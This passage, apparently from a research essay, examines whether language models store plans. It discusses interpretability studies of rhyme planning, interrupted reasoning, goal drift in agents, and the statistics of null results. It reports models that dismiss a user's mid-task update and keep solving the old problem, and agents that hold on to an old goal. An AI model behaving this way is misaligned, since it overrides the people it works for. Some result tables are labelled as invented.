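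In a second experiment, which measured bias, Yan and colleagues gave each model 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution and had it continue with 64 more. They then gave it only its own 64 numbers to continue. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own. But Llama showed almost no difference when the mean was −10, and Qwen's difference wasn't significant at any of the seven means they tried. The experiment also measures an error in the next number, which a model could make or avoid without planning further ahead.

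Even if Yan and colleagues' account is right, it describes a recomputed plan better than a stored one. In their equation, the model infers its plan from the whole text at every step, and an early hidden state predicts later numbers poorly because the plan has since changed. Once the plan stops changing, the regression would work equally well whether the model kept the plan in its cache or worked out the same plan again at each step. Yan and colleagues only read the hidden states. To tell whether the plan is stored or recomputed, they would have to replace the state at one comma, keep all the numbers the same, and see whether the guess three numbers later changed.

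## What interrupted generation shows, and an experiment that would show more

If a model keeps an old goal in its hidden states, that goal might still affect what it writes after the task changes partway through generation. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues changed tasks this way and found large losses in accuracy. These losses don't show that the model had an internal plan, because the abandoned reasoning stayed in the prefix and could have caused them by itself. An experiment that changes the instruction and edits the hidden states, while keeping the already generated text the same, could separate the effect of a stored goal from the effect of that text.

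### Updates inserted into written reasoning

The main experiments used three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. The problems came from GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), the 2024 and 2025 AIME (a harder American competition) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Each test had four steps:

1. Alter a problem so that its answer changes. One original problem asks for the greatest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 8 units and a third side of whole-number length. In the altered version, the two sides are 10 units, the third is a prime number, and the question asks for the least perimeter.
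2. Let the model reason about the altered problem to the end, and record how long the reasoning is.
3. Cut that reasoning off at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length.
4. Insert an update that restores the original problem, let the model continue, and score its answer against the original solution.

GPT-5 drafted the altered problems, and Wu and colleagues checked every one. Models given the altered problems without an update almost never reached the original answers. A correct answer after an update is therefore good evidence that the model used the update rather than remembering the benchmark.

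Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and later updates generally reduced it more. In a check with Qwen3-8B on mathematics, it made little difference whether the update came in the middle of a thought or at the end of a paragraph. Other open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, had the same kinds of failure.

Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates at the 30% point to what they call self-doubt. In these cases, the model's output casts doubt on the update, often by pointing back to the original wording, and then continues with the old problem, even though the system prompt included an instruction to expect updates. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming, and GPT-OSS showed little of it.

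I would treat the 80% with some caution. GPT-5 assigned the labels, and it agreed with the researchers' labels on 88% of 50 samples, which is reasonable. But it labelled only failures, so we don't know how often a model expresses the same doubts and then answers correctly. One published example also seems to mix up two problems. The heading gives a problem about a coloured octagon, with the answer 371, but the model reasons about colouring the sides of four squares and ends with 82, the correct count for a two-by-two grid. This may be only a copying mistake in the appendix.

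Wu and colleagues prevented many of the errors by adding a few sentences around the update, written as if the model were confirming that the update came from the user and starting to revise its reasoning. This prompt guidance eliminated the losses on GSM8K and MATH-500. Accuracy on AIME and LiveCodeBench improved but remained lower than without interruption. A paraphrase of the guidance worked about as well. Putting the update in a new user message worked slightly worse than the guidance, but better than inserting the update with no guidance.

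They also interrupted models without changing the task. When they forced models to stop reasoning and answer, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. When they only asked models to hurry, some stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on the harder tasks fell by up to 30%.

### Why the losses do not reveal an internal plan

After an interruption at 70%, the prefix contains a long attempt at the wrong problem, with the old numbers in its equations. A model with no internal goal would still tend to continue from those equations, much as "starving" makes "rabbit" a likely next word. The prefix may also contain a written plan, such as a note to list the primes below 20 next, and the model can simply follow it.

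The update also contradicts the original request, so the model has to work out which of its earlier results still hold. A later update leaves more results to check and replace, so we should expect it to do more damage even if no hidden state holds a goal. The requests to hurry also lowered accuracy, although they didn't change the goal, so an interruption can disrupt an answer even when there is no old goal to abandon.

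The update also appears in the middle of text that the model would otherwise have written itself, and the model may treat it as a mistake. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted passages that argued against a model's usual preferences, such as a preference for blockbuster games over indie games. When the passage was in the reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases, often without identifying the passage as foreign. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes that earlier studies found only modest detection of altered reasoning, and that yes-or-no questions about it are biased towards "yes". So a model that ignores an update may be rejecting inserted text, but its own report is weak evidence of that.

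The success of prompt guidance is evidence against one kind of plan, a goal that the model cannot revise. The guidance comes after the reasoning stops, so the hidden states for that reasoning are the same with or without it. If those states had held such a goal, a few extra sentences should not have removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500, but they did. Like compliance in the couplet, this result leaves the other three hypotheses open.

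Another system uses similar wording to correct errors. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a program checks a model's calculations as the model writes them. If a check fails, the program keeps the faulty step, deletes everything after it, and adds a correction that begins "Wait", as if the model had noticed the error. Deleting the later text leaves less for the correction to counteract, which is sensible for mathematics. But it would weaken a test for plans, because it also discards the hidden states computed after the faulty step.

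### Old goals in searches, dialogues and investments

Other studies find that models keep working on an old request after a new one arrives, and it is similarly hard to tell why. In *SteerSearch*, Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied models that search for documents to answer questions. A user might ask which team Louis Dunbar played for and then, during the search, ask how many countries that team has played in. Models trained only on questions that stay the same sometimes found the evidence for the new question but answered the old one. Thakur and colleagues call this answer-target anchoring.

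With that training, Qwen2.5-3B answered 11.1% of the interrupted questions correctly, compared with about 34% when it received the original multi-step questions whole. Training on searches with interruptions raised its accuracy on the interrupted questions to 31.3%, and adding a reward for reasoning about the new question raised it to 39.6%. The larger Qwen3-4B started higher and gained less, going from 36.6% to 44.6% after training with interruptions.

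Thakur and colleagues attribute anchoring to a reasoning state that stays tied to the original question. But the ordinary training rewarded only answers to the opening question, so a model could learn to answer whatever came first without storing a goal during any particular search. In the new training, the researchers also removed answers that the model wrote too early, so that it could not repeat them. We therefore can't tell from the improvement whether the old target had been in the hidden states or in the text.

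Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini 2.5 models the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks when the clarified request came first and 42.8% when an ambiguous request came first. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 55.4% and 45.7%. Lin and colleagues also scored old-hypothesis contamination, their term for traces of an interpretation that the user has since ruled out. For example, a model might polish a memo for a board meeting and keep the boardroom tone after the user says the memo is for engineers investigating a failure. The score was 0.256 for coding tasks and 0.125 for writing tasks.

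Lin and colleagues conclude that the model commits to a single hidden interpretation too early. That could be right, but they inferred it from outputs without examining hidden states. In the memo example, the model has already written a version for the board when the correction arrives, so it could be reusing that draft. They also acknowledge that the effect of order may partly reflect a tendency to favour recent text. Contamination is still a useful measure for an experiment that can control for the draft.

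An old goal can also leave traces outside the text. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents that invest a budget each quarter and receive a new goal partway through. Most identified the new goal and put new money into the most profitable shares, as it required, but did not sell the environmental shares they already held. An agent that stored no goal and only decided each quarter how to invest the new money would do the same.

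A delay is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, web agents adapted to most changes within about ten actions, and success then levelled off. Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of tasks ten actions after a user added a requirement, and 55% after thirty. But a website task takes several actions anyway, and the added requirement changed the average total number of actions by less than one for every model. These delays are therefore weak evidence of how long an old goal persisted.

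### A proposed experiment

G. and Lindsey have already changed what a model has stored while leaving the text alone. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and began its answer with "Haggis is". The model also had to report whether someone else had supplied that opening. They then replaced the cached keys and values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis.

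They did this for five subjects. Before the swap, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had supplied the opening. After the swap, the probability was below 0.01 for four subjects and 0.16 for the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it after the model had finished its answer. The new states came from a request that named haggis, and the model only had to judge earlier text, so this is not evidence that the model was using a plan. But the same principle could be used to test whether an old goal affects a line of verse.

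In a proposed experiment, researchers would give a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it begin the next line with "His hunger was like". They would then insert an instruction to end that line with a rhyme for "green". The model might continue with "a ravenous machine". Because the instruction asks for a rhyme rather than a particular word, the new ending doesn't appear in the prefix.

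They run each couplet in four conditions:

- (a) Ordinary run: the model continues after the new instruction, with no edits.
- (b) Old word suppressed: the text is identical, but the researchers suppress "rabbit" in the hidden states at the line break and at each word of the half-written line. They leave the new instruction and everything after it unedited.
- (c) Unrelated feature suppressed: the text is again identical, and the researchers make an edit of the same size at the same positions, but to a feature that has nothing to do with the couplet.
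- (d) New instruction from the start: the original request already asks for a rhyme with "green", and the researchers supply the same half-written line. Where the other runs have the new instruction, this one has a neutral remark such as "please continue".

The half-written line has to be the same throughout because its words affect the ending. In Hanna and Ameisen's couplet test, Qwen3 models that finished steered lines without further steering returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for lines written without steering. The second figure is somewhat inflated because Hanna and Ameisen had selected couplets that rhymed, but the gap suggests that the words written under steering can make the original rhyme less likely.

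Suppressing an unrelated feature shows how much of any effect comes from disturbing the model. Giving the new instruction from the start shows how often the old rhyme appears anyway. The second comparison is rougher, because the text is in a different order and the model would probably not have written that half-line itself.

The size of the suppression also matters. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the old rhyme's features by −3 and the new rhyme's by 7, values they found by manual search. These may suit redirecting a rhyme, but a negative multiplier could act as a signal against the old word, so setting the old feature to zero would be safer here.

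Gemma-3-27B is the best open candidate, because Ma and Rui could change its rhyme by intervening at the line break. Gemma 2 9B is another candidate. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break was somewhat less effective than steering at the rhyme word, but gave similar values on their planning measures. Both models seem to store mainly a sound at the line break, so researchers would have to suppress the rhyme sound of "grab it" rather than the word "rabbit". A Qwen3 model would be a useful comparison, since it seems to retrieve the rhyme only late in the line.

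The researchers should also make the same edits in uninterrupted lines. If suppressing "rabbit" changes how those lines end, the model normally relies on the stored information. The interrupted runs can then show whether the model can stop using it.

### What to measure and what each hypothesis predicts

Success is the share of lines that end on a rhyme for "green", according to a pronouncing dictionary. To measure how many words the model needs to adjust, let $\tau_i$ be the number of words it writes after the interruption in couplet $i$, up to and including the new rhyme. If it never reaches the new rhyme, $\tau_i$ is infinite. The share of lines that have adjusted within $k$ words is

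$$R(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\tau_i\le k]$$

*When Users Change Their Mind* uses the same kind of curve for actions on websites. The curve includes failures, whereas an average over successful lines would leave out the cases where the old goal was strongest. Any line needs a few words to reach its end, so the delay is the difference between this curve and the one for runs that had the new instruction from the start.

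An intrusion is the word "rabbit", an ending that rhymes with "grab it", or a detail that suits only the old word, such as a "long-eared machine". Scorers should not know which condition each line came from.

The fourth measure is the strength of the old and new planned words. If $\mathbf{d}_w$ is a direction that represents word $w$ at layer $\ell$, its strength at position $t$ is

$$s_w(t)=\mathbf{d}_w\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$$

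Researchers would compare how strong "rabbit" and "machine" are at the words before the interruption and at the words after it. The new instruction doesn't change the state at the line break, so "rabbit" could still be strong there even if the model has already replaced that plan at later positions.

| Hypothesis | Success in the ordinary run | Effect of suppressing the old word | Strength of the old word |
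|---|---|---|---|
| Revisable stored plan | High, perhaps after a delay | Fewer intrusions and less delay, if there were any; success stays high | Present from the line break; weakens after the change as the new word takes over |
| Unrevisable stored plan | Low | Success rises sharply | Present from the line break; stays strong after the change |
| Recomputed plan | High | Little or none | Present while the text favours it; the new word replaces it after the change |
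| Improvisation | High | Little or none | Absent until the line is about to end |

All four hypotheses predict that suppressing an unrelated feature will make little difference. A stored plan of either kind can make the ordinary run worse than the run that has the new instruction from the start. If the model recomputes its goal or improvises, the two runs should be similar, apart from any effect of where the instruction appears.

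Only the effect of suppression can distinguish a stored plan that the model can revise from a plan that it recomputes. But if the ordinary run has no delay or intrusions, suppression can't visibly reduce them. The researchers could then feed the same continuation to the model in every condition and compare the probability of "rabbit" at each word. This could reveal an influence too small to change which word the model writes.

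### A worked result with invented numbers

Suppose the researchers run 200 couplets once in each condition and get these results:

| Condition | Lines that end on the new rhyme | Lines with an old-rhyme intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Ordinary run | 90% | 12% |
| (b) Old word suppressed | 91% | 4% |
| (c) Unrelated feature suppressed | 90% | 12% |
| (d) New instruction from the start | 92% | 5% |

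Suppressing the old word reduces the number of lines with intrusions from 24 to 8, a fall of 8 percentage points. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval is about 3 to 13 points. With only 50 couplets, the interval would include zero. If the researchers drew several samples from each couplet, they would have to calculate the interval with the couplet as the unit, as Ma and Rui do with their pairs of prompts.

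This would be good evidence that the earlier hidden states held information favouring the old ending, and that the model still used it after the instruction changed. The words were identical, so they can't explain the difference, and if general damage were the cause, the unrelated suppression should have reduced intrusions too. Recomputation and improvisation both predict little change when researchers suppress the old word, so neither would fully explain these lines. The model also reached the new rhyme 90% of the time, so in most couplets any plan it had could be revised, and a revisable stored plan would fit the results best.

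The true share of couplets with a plan could be much higher than 8% or 12%, because a plan that the model revises cleanly leaves no intrusion. To find out where the plan was, the researchers would have to edit the line break and the half-written line separately, instead of editing both as they did.

The edit might also have removed more than a goal. "Rabbit" is related to carrots and hunger, so suppressing it could change how the model represents the half-written line. To check this, researchers could suppress "donkey", which suits a carrot but doesn't rhyme with "grab it". If that also reduced intrusions to 4%, the effect would probably come from the poem's subject rather than a planned ending. In a model that stores a sound, the edit might instead remove only a record of how the first line ended.

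Another check is to request "rabbit" in the new instruction. A model that has merely lost its old goal should still be able to comply. If it avoids the word, the suppression has added a signal against "rabbit", and the fall from 12% to 4% is no longer good evidence of a stored plan.

If intrusions fell to 4% whichever suppression was used, the suppression itself probably disturbed the model. If they stayed at 12% in both cases, the model might have recomputed its goal or improvised, but the researchers might also have edited the wrong positions or left part of the plan intact.

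## When a failed search supports the claim that there is no plan

If researchers search a model for a plan to end a line on "rabbit" and find nothing, the model may have had no such plan, or the search may have missed it. How strongly the failed search supports the claim that there was no plan depends on what exactly the researchers say is absent and how likely their search was to find it if it was there.

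### Four claims of different scope

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of this feature here | Suppressing a "rabbit" feature at the line break leaves the ending unchanged | Proof that the edit changed the hidden state, and enough samples to exclude an effect worth caring about |
| No plan of this kind on this task | Gemma 2 2B doesn't store the rhyme at the line break when it writes couplets | The same for whole hidden states, at every layer and for many prompts, plus a case where the method does find such a plan |
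| No plan in this model | Gemma 2 2B never plans ahead | Searches for words, sounds and broader goals, on many tasks that the model does well, each search with a known chance of success |
| No plans in language models | Every model improvises | An argument that covers all models, since one confirmed plan refutes the claim |

The claim that no language model stores plans is already hard to defend, because the carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku is good evidence of a stored plan in at least one model. Supporting the claim that a particular model has no plans at all would take far more searching than anyone has done.

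Most failed searches directly support only the narrowest claim, but it is easy to make a broader one without new evidence. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes standards for claims about how models explain themselves, under which a negative result supports only the conclusion "not established". Such a result shows that one intervention, at one site and strength and with one measure of success, produced no evidence of an effect. The model could still have used a different pathway.

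### Do the studies of Gemma 2 2B contradict one another?

Gemma 2 2B is a good test case because three groups have studied how it rhymes and seem to disagree. Nainani and colleagues concluded that it improvises. Maar and colleagues count it among the models that plan. Jacopin first reported that it commits to a rhyme early, then corrected the paper.

Jacopin gave the model four-line poems that stop just before the last word. In the main example, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth reads "And found a hidden passage", so the next word should rhyme with "about". Jacopin tried six methods of making the model choose a word with a different rhyme, and all six scored 0%. A seventh method suppressed transcoder features for words like "out" and added a feature for "around". This raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457 when applied at the final token of the prompt,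 but had no effect at any other position. Jacopin concluded that only methods based on sparse features can detect planning.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. According to the paper's appendix, four of the six failed methods also injected transcoder features. They differed from the successful method in how they chose the features and in not suppressing the original rhyme. The paper also judged them by a stricter measure, which counted a success only if the target word became the most probable one. By that measure, a rise in the target word's probability from almost zero to 0.48 can count as a failure. One of the six methods replaced the whole hidden state and lowered the logit of the model's preferred word (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) by 9.72. The paper reported this very large effect as a 0% success rate.

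In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin limits this claim to the six methods tested and acknowledges that the line break is inert. Only the edit at the final token remains, but the model has nothing left to plan there, so the edit may only make "around" more likely as the next word.

*Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin's follow-up, therefore cut the poems off at the end of the third line, so the model had to write the whole fourth line. When the same "around" feature was active at the line break, "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme didn't change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

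The first count of redirected rhymes was misleading. With the edit, the number of lines ending in the new rhyme group rose from 21 to 38, but some just repeated the injected word. When lines with "around" before the last word were excluded, the count instead fell from 20 to 4. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but the original clearly counted repetitions of the injected word as successes.

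The best test in the follow-up, which needs no features, uses pairs of poems that are identical up to the last word of the third line, which sets a different rhyme in each. Jacopin replaced the hidden state at the line break in one poem with the state from the other, at every layer, and let the model write the fourth line. That line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples with this patch and 4 of 1,260 without it. The two states differed, and the patch made the model slightly more likely to open the line with the other poem's rhyme word (33 lines, compared with 4 without the patch). So the state at the line break contains some information about the word before it, but the model doesn't seem to use that information for the rhyme.

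The table sets these results beside those of the other two groups.

| Test | Edit in Gemma 2 2B | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacopin, six methods | Features, steering vectors or a whole state, at the final prompt token | Target becomes the most probable next word | 0% |
| Jacopin, seventh method | Features, at each position in turn | Probability of the target as the next word | 0.457 at the final token, no effect elsewhere |
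| *Planning or Improvisation?* | Whole state at the line break | The full line takes the new rhyme | 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 |
| Maar and colleagues | Average rhyme direction at the last word of the first line | The second line takes the new rhyme | About as often as the model normally rhymes |
| Nainani and colleagues | Features for later words, in one couplet | Next word, words in between and final word all change | No case before the final word |

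One simple account fits all five results. Gemma 2 2B may store the rhyme sound at the last word of the first line and retrieve it from there when the second line is nearly finished. Steering at that word would then change the rhyme, but replacing the state at the line break would not, and no feature for a particular later word would matter early in the second line.

The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a rhyme sound at the end of the first line counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues count it as one, while Nainani and colleagues look for a particular later word. The two groups also disagree about whether the coming rhyme shapes the words between the end of the first line and the rhyme itself. The evidence against this in Gemma 2 2B comes from one couplet and from features for particular words, so it is weak evidence about the influence of a sound.

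The follow-up also tried to repeat the steering experiment on three models, including this one. The direction of the effect varied between models. But the follow-up steered only at the layer 80% of the way through each network, so its results are weak evidence about steering at the lower layers where the original experiment usually worked best.

The combined evidence supports the claim that Gemma 2 2B doesn't rely on a rhyme stored at the line break in poems like these (second row of the first table). It doesn't support the claim that the model never plans, because the same search that found no plan in the carrot couplet labelled 13 short programs by this model as planned.

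### How likely the search was to find a plan

Detection power is the probability that a test finds a plan of a stated kind and size if there is one. Let $d$ be the detection power, $f$ the probability that the test reports a plan when there is none, and $\pi$ the probability of a plan before the test. After a null result, the probability of a plan is

$$P(\text{plan}\mid\text{null})=\frac{(1-d)\,\pi}{(1-d)\,\pi+(1-f)(1-\pi)}$$

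Suppose the prior probability of a plan is $\pi=0.5$ and the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no plan. If its power is only 0.3, it misses 70% of plans, and a null result lowers the probability of a plan only slightly, to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.475), or 0.42. If the power is 0.95, the same null result lowers it to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.475), or 0.05.

Repeating a weak test can help, but only if the repeats fail independently. Six independent tests with a power of 0.3, all with null results, would lower the probability that there is a plan from 0.5 to 0.14. Jacopin's six failed methods all edited the same position and used the same strict measure, so if one of them missed a plan for either reason, the others probably would have too. In the worst case, the six failures provide no more evidence than one, and the probability falls only to 0.42.

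We can't work out detection power from the null result itself, and researchers rarely measure it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does so for a different test, which checks whether a feature matters for predicting the word associated with it. For each feature, the paper removes a direction that should matter, the one that most directly changes the word's score, and records how often the test notices. The results for two small Pythia models were:

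| Model and layer | Test noticed the removal | Removal had the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |

The last column gives the share of cases where removing the direction harmed predictions of the word less than it harmed other predictions. This happened almost every time at layer 8 of the larger model, so the control failed there and the 7% doesn't show that the test is insensitive. The paper uses the control only where this happened in fewer than 10% of cases, which leaves the two settings in the smaller model. It also notes that the same score determines both whether the control is valid and whether the test detected it, so 79% and 100% may be somewhat too high.

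If a search for rhymes had a power of 0.79, a null result would lower the probability of a plan from 0.5 to 0.18. These figures are not evidence about rhymes, but they show that power can differ a lot between two layers of one model. A single power for "finding plans" would also be misleading, because a test might find 95% of plans for a particular word and almost none of the plans for a sound.

### What a count of zero allows

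When a test succeeds in 0 of $n$ attempts, the true rate could still be above zero. The one-sided 95% bound is the highest rate $p$ at which $n$ failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Jacopin reports an upper bound of 26% on the rhyme rate for an experiment in which Gemma 2 2B skipped its layers 22 to 25 and wrote ten couplets, none of which rhymed. The paper says that skipping these layers destroys rhyming. But with all its layers in place, the model rhymed in only 2 of 10 couplets, and if its usual rate is 20%, ten couplets will contain no rhyme 11% of the time. A better comparison is with a run that skipped only layers 24 and 25, where 8 of 10 couplets rhymed. That difference is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that layers 22 and 23 matter.

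The paper's other result of zero comes from a test of fact recall in Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin replaced the hidden states of the words naming a fact's subject with hidden states for another subject. In the last four of the model's 16 layers, this changed none of 596 predictions. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of changed predictions. The formula above gives 0.50%, or 0.62% if we replace 5% with 2.5%, as for a two-sided interval. So the paper seems to report a one-sided bound for the first experiment and a two-sided one for the second.

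That slip matters much less than the fact that the 596 predictions come from only 89 pairs of prompts. If tests on the same pair tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence may be closer to 0 of 89, which raises the bound to 3.3%. The zero result also doesn't establish Jacopin's conclusion that the model's decision is irrevocable from layer 12 on, because by then the model may have copied the fact to the final position, where an edit could still change the answer.

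A bound also applies only to the outcome the researchers counted. With one of the six failed methods, the target word never became the most probable word in 2,520 evaluations. Taken at face value, that bounds the rate of that outcome at 0.12%, but it doesn't limit how often the method made the target much more likely without making it the most probable word.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

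Comparing 11 lines with 4 in the line-break experiment gives a p-value of 0.12, so the data don't rule out zero effect. They might not rule out a large effect either, because in a small enough experiment almost any effect gives a p-value above 0.05. Supporting the claim that there is no plan requires a test of whether the data rule out a large effect.

In an equivalence test, researchers choose the smallest effect that matters, $\delta$, then try to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large. If effects in both directions matter, they run one test in each direction. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. For a redirected rhyme, only an increase matters, so the upper end of the interval has to be below $\delta$.

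The follow-up reports enough data for a rough equivalence test, though it doesn't run one. The patch raised the share of redirected lines from 0.3% to 0.9%. If all the lines are independent, the 90% interval for the increase runs from about 0 to 1.1 percentage points.

To choose $\delta$, we need to know how large the effect could have been. Without the patch, only 357 of 1,260 lines (28%) took the poem's own rhyme, so even if the line break alone determined the rhyme, we would expect the patch to redirect only about 28% of lines. If we don't care about an influence smaller than a tenth of that, $\delta$ is 2.8 points. The upper end of the interval, 1.1 points, is well below $\delta$, so the experiment supports the claim that the line break has no influence that matters here. It doesn't support that claim for someone who cares about an influence of one point. A result of 0 redirected lines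 out of 10 would be too weak even for a $\delta$ of 2.8 points, because it would take 0 out of about 107 to bring the upper end down to 2.8%.

This calculation is optimistic in two ways. The 1,260 lines come from seven pairings of poems, and lines from the same pairing are presumably alike, so the real interval is wider. We also chose $\delta$ after seeing the result, when it's easy to pick a convenient value. Researchers should fix it in advance.

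*Planning or Improvisation?* states the smallest effect it could detect, which few papers on planning do. This was a redirect rate of 1.4% in the patching experiment and between 1.3% and 6.1% in the experiments that steered features at the line break, depending on the model and the transcoder. All of these experiments would easily have detected an effect as large as the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where 70% of lines ended in the injected word.

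Another null result in the same paper has no such limit. Jacopin classified every active feature at several positions and reports that features pointing to the coming rhyme are never more common at the line break than in the middle of a line. But the results table shows them slightly more common at the line break in three of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme (0.76% against 0.69%, for instance). These differences may well be noise, but with one prompt per combination and no stated $\delta$, the count supports little beyond those seven prompts.

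### Cases where the answer is known

If a method finds nothing even in a positive control, its failure elsewhere means little. The follow-up compared two kinds of transcoder in Llama 3.2 1B, and one appeared to have no effect, raising the target's probability by less than one in a million. The rule for ranking features was at fault, and with a corrected rule the same transcoder raised the probability by 0.87 to 0.92. If nobody had expected it to work, the first result could easily have been published as a null result.

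The line-break experiment has careful negative controls. In one, replacing a hidden state with an identical copy changed nothing. This suggests the method doesn't produce spurious effects, but it could still miss a stored rhyme. The obvious positive control is Gemma 2 9B, where Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break. If the same patching code also changed the rhyme in that model, the null result in Gemma 2 2B would be considerably stronger evidence against a stored rhyme.

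Jacopin used fact recall as a control for the six failed methods. Adding the difference between the hidden states for two countries changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%. The same procedure gave less than 0.5% for each of 20 rhyme groups. The procedure can therefore write information into the model that changes an answer. But the model retrieves and writes a fact immediately, whereas a plan has to last through several words, so this control shows that the software works more than it shows that the search could find a plan.

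Researchers could get closer by putting a plan into the model themselves. The simplest way is to add a vector for a word at the line break and check whether the search finds it. This doesn't work in Gemma 2 2B, because the model writes the word immediately instead of at the end of the line. A more reliable way would be to train a copy of the model to write couplets while blocking all attention from the second line to the first. Information about the rhyme could then reach the second line only through the line break, so a copy that learned to rhyme would have to store that information there.

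Suppose the search finds the stored rhyme in 38 of 40 couplets by this copy (the numbers are invented). The estimated power is 95%, with a one-sided lower bound of about 85%. At 85% power, a null result in the original model lowers the probability of a plan from 0.5 to 0.14. Even 85% is probably too high for a natural plan, which might be weaker or have a backup elsewhere, because the training forces the copy to depend entirely on the line break. The researchers could block attention in only some of the training examples to make copies that depend less on the line break, then measure how quickly the power falls.

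Networks that play games could also serve as good controls, because researchers can work out the best moves independently and compare them with what they find inside the network. According to Nainani and colleagues, Jenner and colleagues found representations of good moves up to three half-moves ahead in the chess network Leela Chess Zero, and Bush and colleagues found representations of a planned sequence of box moves in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares.

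A method that finds look-ahead in a chess network might still miss a planned rhyme in a language model. The chess network looks ahead while it evaluates a single position, and it can recompute its plan from the board on its next turn. It is therefore a positive control for finding recomputed plans, not stored ones. A Sokoban agent that carries a hidden state from move to move is closer to a model that stores a rhyme. Even so, the agent's planned moves refer to squares that are already in its input, while a planned rhyme is a word that isn't in the text yet.

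### Why success with one representation may not carry over

Every method assumes something about how a model represents its goal. Steering with an average difference assumes that the goal corresponds to one direction in the hidden state. A search through features assumes that the transcoder has a feature for the goal. Either assumption can hold for facts but not for rhymes, or for rhymes in one model but not in another.

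Jacopin ran into this limit when trying to extend the feature method from poems to code and cooking. Jacopin scanned about 2.5 million transcoder features for Gemma 2 2B and found 1,883 apparent matches for programming terms and 628 for cooking terms, but judged all of them to be false. For example, the features matched to "long" respond to the ordinary adjective rather than the number type in programming, and those matched to "ground" respond to the word as used in "ground floor" rather than "ground beef". Jacopin notes that the model might still plan in these domains in ways the method can't detect.

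Nainani and colleagues used a different set of features to study the same model's programs, and one of the plans they found depends on a feature that promotes "sort". Jacopin's scan would probably have rejected such a feature, since "sort" is also an ordinary English verb. But a model could use a general feature for sorting to plan a line of code, so the absence of code-specific features is only weak evidence that the model has no plans for code.

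The choice of a single feature can matter as much as the choice of method. In one Qwen3 model, *Planning or Improvisation?* replaced the feature that best matched a rhyme group with the one that best matched the target word. The largest increase in the target's probability went from 3.5 times its baseline to 33,860 times. A researcher who had stopped after the first feature would have reported that steering hardly works in this model. (Even the larger increase brought the probability only to 0.009, too little to change much of the text.)

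Patching a whole hidden state avoids these assumptions because it carries over everything at that position, in whatever form the model uses. This is the main reason to trust the null result at the line break more than the feature-based null results. But the patch covers only one position, so it would miss a rhyme stored at the last word of the line or spread over several words.

### Where the burden of proof lies

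One could object that this is too much to ask of sceptics. Anyone who says that a model has a hidden plan is adding something to our account of the model, and should have to provide evidence for it. Nobody can search every position, layer and form of representation. If people answer each failed search by saying that the plan must be somewhere else, no failed search can count against the claim that models plan.

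A search that finds nothing gives us no reason to believe in a plan, and researchers who believe in one should say what kind it is and what result would count against it. The claim that Gemma 2 2B stores its rhyme at the line break was specific enough to test in this way, and the results counted against it. Those who still think the model plans its rhymes now have to propose something more specific, such as a sound stored at the end of the first line that shapes the words leading up to the rhyme.

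But the sceptic's default only justifies not asserting a plan. "The model improvises" is also a claim about how the model works, and it predicts, for instance, that nothing representing the ending should affect the words in the middle of the line. An earlier version of Jacopin's follow-up stated improvisation as a finding. After reviewers objected, the current version calls it an inference from absence and says that a plan at the line break is "not recovered", which is weaker than saying that there isn't one.

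The sceptic may also start from a lower prior. With a prior of 0.1 instead of 0.5, a null result from a test with a power of 0.3 lowers the probability of a plan from 0.10 to 0.08. The sceptic is then quite confident that there is no plan, but almost all of that confidence predates the search, so it would be a mistake to cite the search as the reason for it.

The evidence needed from a failed search also depends on how people will use the result. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it has no hidden plans has to show that the search would have found them. Less evidence is needed when a paper only reports that it found no sign of a small model planning its rhymes, because a mistake there would have few consequences.

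### A checklist for reporting a null

1. State the claim with its limits: the model and version, the task, the number of prompts, and the kind of plan.
2. Show that the model can do the task. The line-break patching experiment left out Llama 3.2 1B because that model rhymed in at most 8% of lines on the prompts it required.
3. List every position, layer and strength tested, and say how many words the model still had to write after the edit.
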